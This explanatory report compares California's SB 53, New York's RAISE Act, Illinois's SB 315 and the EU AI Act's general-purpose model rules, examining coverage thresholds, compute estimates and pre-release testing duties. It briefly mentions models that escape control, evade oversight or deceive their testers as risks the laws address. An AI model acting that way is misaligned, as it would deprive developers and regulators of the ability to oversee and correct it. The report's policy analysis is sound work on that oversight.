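# California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's general-purpose AI rules as a common safety floor

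## The three laws and the argument for a common floor

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what developers can currently build, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As of December 2026, three laws contain the main binding safety duties for companies that make these models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. All three address severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. None of them requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

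One of several arguments supporters make for laws of this kind is that if every developer has to do the same minimum of safety work, none gains a competitive advantage by doing less. A minimum that binds all relevant competitors alike is a uniform floor. Whether the three laws provide one depends on what they require, which companies they cover, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

### Who passed the laws, and when they apply

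Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), supplied the principles for the new bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

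New York's legislature acted earlier, but its law takes effect later. On 12 June 2025, both houses passed the RAISE Act, which Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored. Governor Kathy Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (reproduced in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws a week earlier (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

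The 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act replaces the article that the 2025 law had created with a new one, much of it word for word the same as California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules spread to other states. Because the amendment changed so much, descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are often wrong about the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

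The EU moved first, enacting the AI Act in June 2024. The Act entered into force that August, but its duties came in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the duties.

| Law | Adopted | Duties apply from | Enforcement from |
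|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same dates as the duties |

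The European rules consist of a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act requires developers of a "model with systemic risk", the EU's term for its most capable class of models, to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, and track and report serious incidents. It contains little detail on how to do this. The Code provides that detail, and its signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to a July 2026 guide by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, signatories write a safety and security framework, send the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the EU market, and give their risk staff adequate resources.

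OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, but Meta declined. All five have the same legal duty under the Act, but the Code's agreed list of steps for meeting it covers only the four that signed. Meta has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies, and the Commission then judges whether those means are good enough.

Illinois has since passed a fourth law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It repeats most of SB 53 and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not have to judge whether the developer's models are safe.

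### The racing argument

Careful work before a release takes money and, probably more important, time. The EU Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release, which is about a month. In that time, a rival that skips this step could launch a comparable model and take customers, investors and staff.

Suppose two developers both understand this. Each might prefer that both test thoroughly, but neither can bring that about alone, because a developer that waits while the other releases its model falls behind. Each therefore has a reason to test less, whatever the other does, and both can end up taking more risk than either wanted, even if neither is reckless or indifferent to safety.

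More competitors make the problem worse, at least in theory. A developer with one rival can watch it closely, and an unspoken understanding between the two may hold. As the number of rivals grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners, and the developer has to reckon with the least careful of them. Private agreements also become harder to reach and police.

A legal duty on all developers is supposed to solve this. Each company would still bear the expense of the month, but a careful developer would no longer fall behind its rivals, because they would have to spend the month too.

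Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53 a few weeks before the signing. Without the law, Anthropic (2025) wrote, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". With it, they would compete on "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic has an interest in the law, since it said in the same statement that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed. A company that already meets a standard loses little, and may gain, when the law holds its rivals to it. The statement is still useful evidence that a leading developer thinks the pressure is real. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 relieves that pressure. The level playing field Anthropic described is one of disclosure, and companies that disclose equally may still do unequal safety work.

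Politicians used similar language. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 turns companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field" in *What They Are Saying*, a press release issued while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says the RAISE Act "sets a new floor for AI safety". Hochul spoke of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

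For the argument to work for any particular law, five things have to be true:

1. The law covers every relevant competitor. A strong rival outside its reach avoids the cost that the others bear. In a bad case the law increases the pressure on the companies it does cover.
2. Its duties are the same for each competitor. If one company can satisfy the law with a week's work and another needs three months, the advantage of doing less has survived in a different form.
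3. The duties demand more than firms would do anyway.
4. Authorities find violations and punish them, and developers expect this. Otherwise the law binds only the companies that would have behaved well without it.
5. Meeting the duty changes what it pays to do. A company can comply fully with a rule about paperwork and still find that rushing a release is the profitable choice.

The sections below test these premises in turn. None has to hold perfectly. For example, a law that covers most of the serious competitors may still remove most of the gain from cutting corners.

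The requirement that duties go beyond existing practice looks at first sight like the most vulnerable of the five, because lawmakers came close to conceding that the duties don't. The California legislature's opening findings say that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks as a best practice, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's findings use the same words. *What is California’s AI safety law?*, a Brookings commentary, describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claim to do, "leveling the playing field rather than creating entirely new duties". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed and that the more modest ones, which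 mirror industry practice, became law.

That does not defeat the argument, because the law should be compared with what developers would do later without it. Anthropic was worried about companies dialing back. A duty that adds nothing to current practice could still matter a good deal in two years if competition has become fiercer and voluntary programs would otherwise have shrunk. It could also matter immediately for developers that lag behind. According to the California findings, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". A floor set at common practice requires no change from the leaders but requires those below it to improve. How much they must improve depends on the kind of duty.

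### Procedural duties and substantive standards, floors and ceilings

A procedural duty requires someone to write, publish, file or follow a process, but doesn't set a level of safety to reach. For example, a rule that every restaurant must write a food safety plan, post it on the wall and follow it is procedural. A substantive standard sets the result to be achieved or the test a product must pass. A rule that restaurants must keep chilled food below a given temperature is substantive, and an inspector can check it with a thermometer without reading the plan.

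SB 53 is procedural. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that legislators had in the bill's final week, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the word "whether" gives them a lot of discretion.

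However, large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that promises a certain test before each release and then skips it has broken the law, and under SB 53 it faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In effect, each developer writes its own substantive standard and the state enforces it, which gives the law more force than a pure disclosure rule. But companies under the same legal duty can have quite different obligations in practice, depending on how much each chose to promise. A cautious legal department also has a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. The racing argument depends on every competitor having the same duties, which a uniformly worded law does not guarantee.

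The RAISE Act has the same structure, with one difference in wording. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The version that the New York legislature first passed would also have required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The amended law omits that standard, which was substantive but loose.

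European law falls somewhere between the two. Under the Code, a signatory must justify to the AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market, and its security measures must protect at least against insiders and non-state outside attackers. These requirements have some substance, but the signatory's own framework describes how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, so here too the developer sets much of the standard.

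The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors light regulation, defends procedural duties in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency. This is reasonable, since a legislature that had written specific tests into law in 2024 would probably be enforcing obsolete ones now. ARI responds that a federal law could give agencies the power to set and revise minimum standards, which would keep substantive requirements without fixing their details in statute. The disagreement is partly about whether officials could do that competently and fast enough, and there is little experience to go on.

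The other distinction is between a floor, such as a minimum wage, and a ceiling, such as a cap on rents. In regulation, the ceiling that matters is usually a limit on lawmakers. A national law can set a minimum and let states require more, or it can forbid them to go beyond that minimum.

The state laws set a floor for developers. California encourages but does not require companies to make disclosures better than industry practice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", so complying with them does not excuse a developer from stricter rules elsewhere. California and Illinois also set a ceiling for local governments by barring cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. A federal law that displaced the state laws would do the same to the states.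 Under the racing argument, a ceiling does harm only when the floor is too low, because it keeps the floor from rising.

### "Trust but verify"

The discussion so far judges the laws by an aim that lawmakers may have had only in part, or not at all. The approach behind SB 53 is called "trust but verify", a phrase that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control talks with the Soviet Union and that the California working group adopted in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, gives the fullest account of how the approach is supposed to work.

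The Carnegie report starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government which regulates early may lock in rules that do not work, while one which waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Assembly committee had cited the same dilemma, taking it from the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 tries to resolve the dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts the companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it. Public bodies then get some means of checking the companies' claims. The report says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and later legislators can use the evidence to write better rules.

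Some of the people behind this account have ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, co-led the working group whose principles SB 53 follows, and has since joined Anthropic. Another member of the writing group now works at Cal OES. Their description of the law's purpose still fits the statute well, because its provisions suggest that the legislature expects to revisit the subject. Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the law's definitions of covered models and developers. New York's new AI office must also report every year, from 2028, and can recommend amendments.

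The statutory findings also cover evidence much more than racing. California's come closest to the competition argument in a sentence saying that a transparent evidence environment lets policymakers "align incentives" to protect consumers and recognize leading safety practices. New York's legislators copied that sentence but left out "align incentives". Both states list competition, alongside accountability and public trust, among the things that transparency can advance, whereas the racing argument treats competition as the source of the danger. Both legislatures also declare that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which reads like an admission that the new duties do not themselves secure that care.

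Wiener's office did invoke a level playing field, so there is some basis for applying the competition test to SB 53. But the findings the legislature enacted are a better guide to the law's purpose than a press release written to win the governor's signature, and judging the law by one aim or the other can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. Suppose a developer weakens its testing because a rival is about to launch, then publishes the revised framework within 30 days with a justification, as SB 53 requires. The developer has complied with that requirement, and California has learned something about competitive pressure that may help it write the next law, but SB 53 has failed as a floor under safety work.

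## Which developers and models are covered

A floor relieves competitive pressure only if it binds the companies that create the pressure. Each law identifies the companies it covers by a test rather than by name, and the test starts with how much computation went into training a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, and has no revenue test.

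### The scope rules

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer or is under the same control. A large technology company's revenue therefore counts towards the threshold for a start-up it controls, but normally not for one in which it holds only a minority stake.

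SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to write and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the final text, the law's fines apply only to large developers, so it does little to enforce these duties on smaller ones.

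The RAISE Act copies these definitions and adds a territorial limit. The New York State Legislature's amended text applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". SB 53 has no such clause and may therefore reach beyond California's borders, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The RAISE Act also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. These exemptions probably have little effect on competition, since universities can rarely afford training on this scale.

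The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 also counted some models made by "knowledge distillation" as frontier models. In distillation, a developer uses a frontier model to train a smaller one, and the act covered the smaller model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to DLA Piper (2025). The 2026 amendment dropped that clause, so a company can now distill a strong model and stay outside the state laws as long as its own training compute remains under the threshold.

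In the EU, the legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that they do once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets out these rules, as well as a grace period for compliance until 2 August 2027 that applies only to models already on the market before August 2025.

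### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models covers both methods.

The design method starts from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and from its training data, which developers count in tokens (words or parts of words). When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives:

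training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a firm trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A firm whose largest model was trained with almost five times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk would still be at just under half the threshold in California and New York. In the EU, the firm must assess and reduce systemic risks unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most capable. It has no duties under the two state laws, however large its revenue.

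The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed reached in practice. If the firm used 16,000 chips capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran them for 90 days at 40 percent of peak, the result would be about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders rarely have all the numbers for either method, so they often cannot tell whether a developer near a threshold has crossed it.

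Many recent models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. R1, which was built on V3, was therefore probably well below both thresholds, even though the California Assembly committee's staff analysis listed it among modern frontier models.

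### Fine-tuning and open weights

Developers usually keep training a model after the main run, by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The state laws add the compute used for this training to the original total. If the firm in the example used another 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, its total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and the state laws would apply. The EU also counts cumulatively. The Commission's guidelines treat later work by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

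In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the model above. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company must then meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most fine-tuning, including the kind that removes a model's safeguards, uses far less compute, so the people who do it generally don't have these duties.

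The state laws are less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. Their definition of a frontier model counts the compute from the original training run, so a lightly modified copy might seem to qualify. However, they define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model, which suggests that a company making small changes to another's model is not one. Business groups asked California's legislature to state that the original developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party substantially modifies the model, but the enacted definitions do not say so.

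These questions come up most often with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. The state laws don't exempt these models. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, because "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification. The EU excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. An open-weight developer remains responsible when other companies build its model into products for the EU market, unless it has explicitly excluded that market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

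### Five invented developers

The table applies the rules to five invented developers. According to METR, Illinois's SB 315 uses the same scope tests as SB 53, so it has no separate column.

| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue, sells worldwide | All duties | All duties, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | All systemic-risk duties |
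| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million revenue, sells in the US and EU | Short model report, incident reports and a few other duties; no fines | Much the same | All systemic-risk duties |
| European firm: 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $1 billion revenue | None | None | All systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Foreign open-weight developer: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, no local offices | All duties on paper | All duties on paper, if the model is deployed or operating in New York | All systemic-risk duties on paper |
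| Laboratory using its strongest model only internally: 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion revenue from older products | Framework and internal-use duties; no public model report until release | The same, if the model is developed or operating partly in New York | Probably none for that model, depending on how the laboratory uses it |

Only the large US laboratory has full, enforceable duties in all three jurisdictions. The start-up has trained a model with four times as much compute as the European firm, but neither has to write a safety framework under the state laws, and both have the same duties in the EU.

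A foreign developer's duties under the RAISE Act may have little effect. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) points out that New York's Attorney General has no practical way to obtain records or collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no US presence.

### Models that stay inside the company

California and the EU differ most on the hardest of the five cases, a laboratory that uses its models only internally. SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also regularly send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of that risk. Only the public report depends on releasing the model to outsiders.

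The European duties depend on "placing on the market", which normally means making a model available in the EU for the first time. If a developer intends to sell a model there, the duties begin before release, because the developer must notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold. A model that nobody outside the company will ever use is harder to classify. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

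The European Commission treats some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. This applies when a company uses the model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or when its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that ran its own model behind its customer service would probably be covered. The position is much less clear for a laboratory whose unreleased model writes code and designs experiments for the next commercial model, because that work could be seen as essential to the eventual product or as ordinary research. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

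The RAISE Act also has a gap, because it covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating in New York. It would not apply if a laboratory trained a model in Texas and only its staff in California used it. It might apply if a few engineers also used the model from an office in Manhattan.

SB 53's rule is better for the racing argument. A strong internal model can speed up a company's research and give it an advantage over rivals well before the model has any customers. If the duties began only at release, a company could avoid them by keeping its model internal.

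### The developers covered in 2026

In July 2026, METR named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to the state laws and the EU's rules. The group has probably grown since SB 53 passed. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26 FLOP. Earlier that year, when the bill's revenue threshold was still $100 million, *SB 53 FAQs* reported that only two developers were known to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. Unless the legislature raises the compute threshold, more developers will cross it as training runs get larger.

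Other cases are less certain. Meta is bound in the EU and easily passes the states' revenue test, so its position under the state laws depends on whether any of its models has passed 10^26 FLOP. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* includes Meta, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek among the makers of frontier models in 2026, but it uses the term loosely, so being listed does not establish that a developer's models meet any law's definition. Whether the state laws cover Mistral and DeepSeek could depend on both the compute and revenue tests.

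New York's law should make it easier to tell which developers are covered. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and the state's new AI office must publish a list of those that have filed. SB 53 creates no such register, so companies must infer whether a competitor is covered from its published documents and what is known about its training runs.

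### The case for and against a revenue test

The main argument for the $500 million threshold is that it spares small firms. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Anthropic likewise told the legislature that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. A large company can assign several people to write a framework and prepare regular summaries for the state more easily than a start-up with forty staff can.

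The compute test seems to weaken this argument, because it already excludes nearly all the firms that the revenue test is supposed to protect. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips may lower the cost, but a company that can afford anything like this is not small in the usual sense, even if it has almost no revenue.

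The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued the opposite in a letter to legislators. They said the bill should regulate according to a model's risk, not its developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The groups represent large technology companies that stand to gain if the law also binds their smaller rivals, but they could cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because they may miss key players. The report also said that training compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option", as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) noted.

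DeepSeek is a poor example here because, by the estimate above, V3 would have fallen below SB 53's compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would have made no difference. The California report also objected that revenue thresholds could cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by requiring developers to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

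The objection is stronger against a well-funded start-up like the one in the table. It may have no products yet, but it competes for investors and researchers, and a surprise release could push a larger laboratory to hurry its own. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million one year to $2 billion the next does not become a large developer until the following January. This gap closes if the start-up succeeds commercially, so it is probably a less serious problem for a common floor than foreign rivals or models that become highly capable with little compute.

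A test based on spending would catch the start-up sooner. In a separate essay, the Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) proposed applying rules to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. New York's original definition of a large developer was also based on compute, but the amendment replaced it with California's revenue test.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned that better algorithms, more efficient hardware and distillation can all make compute thresholds obsolete. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but the final version only has the Department of Technology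 advise the legislature.

The California Department of Technology invited public comments on the three definitions until June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, but changing them will require a new statute. In the EU, the Commission must adjust the threshold itself when technology makes that necessary.

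## What testing the laws require before release

Testing probably takes up much of the time in a careful release, so a common floor would improve safety most by requiring every developer to test. None of the three laws lists tests with pass marks. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories a fairly detailed testing method, while California and New York let each large developer choose its own tests.

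### Article 55 and the Code's method

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Article 55 doesn't specify a test, a score, a minimum testing period, an outside evaluator or how much risk may remain after mitigation.

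Once the EU publishes a harmonized technical standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Code gives weaker protection. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

Under the Code, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the EU market. The assessment has four steps:

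1. Identify the systemic risks. The Code specifies four for every model, and the signatory must search for others.
2. Analyze each risk. The signatory gathers background information such as incident records, evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the signatory has written into its own framework.
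4. If they are not acceptable, add safety or security measures and repeat the assessment.

This loop is the closest current law comes to barring a release, because a signatory that judges a risk unacceptable has to reduce it before launching. However, the signatory sets the risk tiers itself, and its framework has to justify them and outline the safeguards each would need. Suppose one developer sets a threshold at the point where a model gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a known pathogen. If a new model crosses that threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer has to wait. A rival with a higher threshold could release a model with identical test results. The AI Office can dispute the rival's justification, and since August 2026 it has had the power to restrict a model, but it has no common threshold to apply.

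The Code pushes signatories towards common methods. According to its recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. In principle, this standard rises whenever one developer or outside evaluator finds a better test. Signatories must also run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute. These can be automated and need not meet the Code's full evaluation standards.

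### What the Code expects of evaluators

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model refuses one question about hacking, that is weak evidence of what a criminal could get from it with a week, programming tools and several hundred attempts. Evaluators call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and that match the abilities of likely misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. Testers might give the model more computing time, connect it to software tools, write better prompts or fine-tune it. The methods must also reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers.

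According to METR, the Code says evaluators should have access, where appropriate and compatible with security, to the model's activations (its internal numerical states), the scores it assigns to possible next words, its written reasoning, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They may also need to know about the training data and earlier test results, and they need enough staff and computing power. The commitment is to give evaluators adequate time, and the twenty business days of access before release are a recommendation.

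Suppose a signatory plans to release its first systemic-risk model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. To follow the recommendation, it would give evaluators access by 1 February. It must confirm its framework by 15 February, two weeks before the release, and send the AI Office a model report before the model goes on the market. Evaluators can start on a nearly finished version while engineers complete other work, so the testing may delay the launch by less than a month. The delay is longer if the evaluators find a problem that the developer has to fix and retest.

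The Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts this among the Code's improvements on existing practice. According to METR, developers should bring in such evaluators for each new frontier model and then at least every six months for their most capable models.

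The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes two exceptions. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if it made reasonable efforts but could not find qualified ones, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the Code's process.

The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, where another month of outside testing might reveal very little. But the developer makes the comparison, based partly on benchmark scores, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to describe a substantial upgrade as a minor one. The exception for unavailable evaluators could also produce uneven results, since few organizations can do this work. A developer that already works with an evaluator might use the month for outside testing, while a competitor truthfully reports that no qualified evaluator was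 available.

Meta did not sign the Code, so it has not committed to the Code's rules on outside evaluators or access. Until the Commission judges Meta's alternative, competitors cannot be sure that Meta has to spend as much time on testing as they do.

### The developer's own tests in California and New York

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, and several concern testing. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The state doesn't choose the thresholds or say what must happen when a model crosses one.

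Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it and found that neither explicitly required a specific test. New York's later amendment brought its law closer to California's but did not add such a requirement. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a November survey of California's laws, also found no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

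Developers are bound by their own frameworks, so what they must do depends heavily on how those frameworks are worded. One developer's framework might promise a four-week biological weapons evaluation by outside experts before every major release, and promise to hold back any model that exceeds a stated threshold. Another's might say only that the company considers biological risks "as appropriate" and takes the findings into account. If both release a model without running any biological tests, the first has clearly broken the law, but the second might have a defense.

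It is uncertain how well that defense would work. METR argues that Illinois's SB 315, which closely follows SB 53, makes the assessments themselves compulsory, because a developer must publish a summary of the assessments its framework calls for and their results. This seems right, but a developer whose framework calls for little testing still has to do little. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" makes it harder for a developer to be vague, but it could still describe a minimal testing program in detail.

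| Law or document | Who chooses the tests | Outside testing or audit | Whether a result can bar release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The developer, following the state of the art | Article 55 does not specify any | No stated pass mark, but the developer must mitigate systemic risks |
| Code of Practice | The signatory, within the Code's methods | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Yes, if the risk fails the signatory's own criteria |
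| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer | Whatever the framework promises | Only if the framework says so |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | Yearly audit of procedure from 2028 | Only if the framework says so |

### Which risks the assessments cover

The laws also differ on which risks developers have to look for. The Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The state laws cover the first two in similar terms, but they cover only part of cyber offense and don't cover harmful manipulation. A developer that sells only in the United States therefore has no duty under them to examine whether its model could be used to deceive or manipulate people on a large scale.

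The difference on cyberattacks is less obvious but may matter more. The state laws cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention, while the Code covers cyber offense in general. If a model helps a criminal group write software for an attack that the group directs itself, the harm falls within the Code's category but probably outside the state definition. The state laws do, however, cover expert-level help to people who want to make weapons.

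The state definition also sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from other sources. The EU definition has no numerical threshold. A risk qualifies if it could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. This definition covers more kinds of harm but leaves developers more room to disagree about when a risk meets it.

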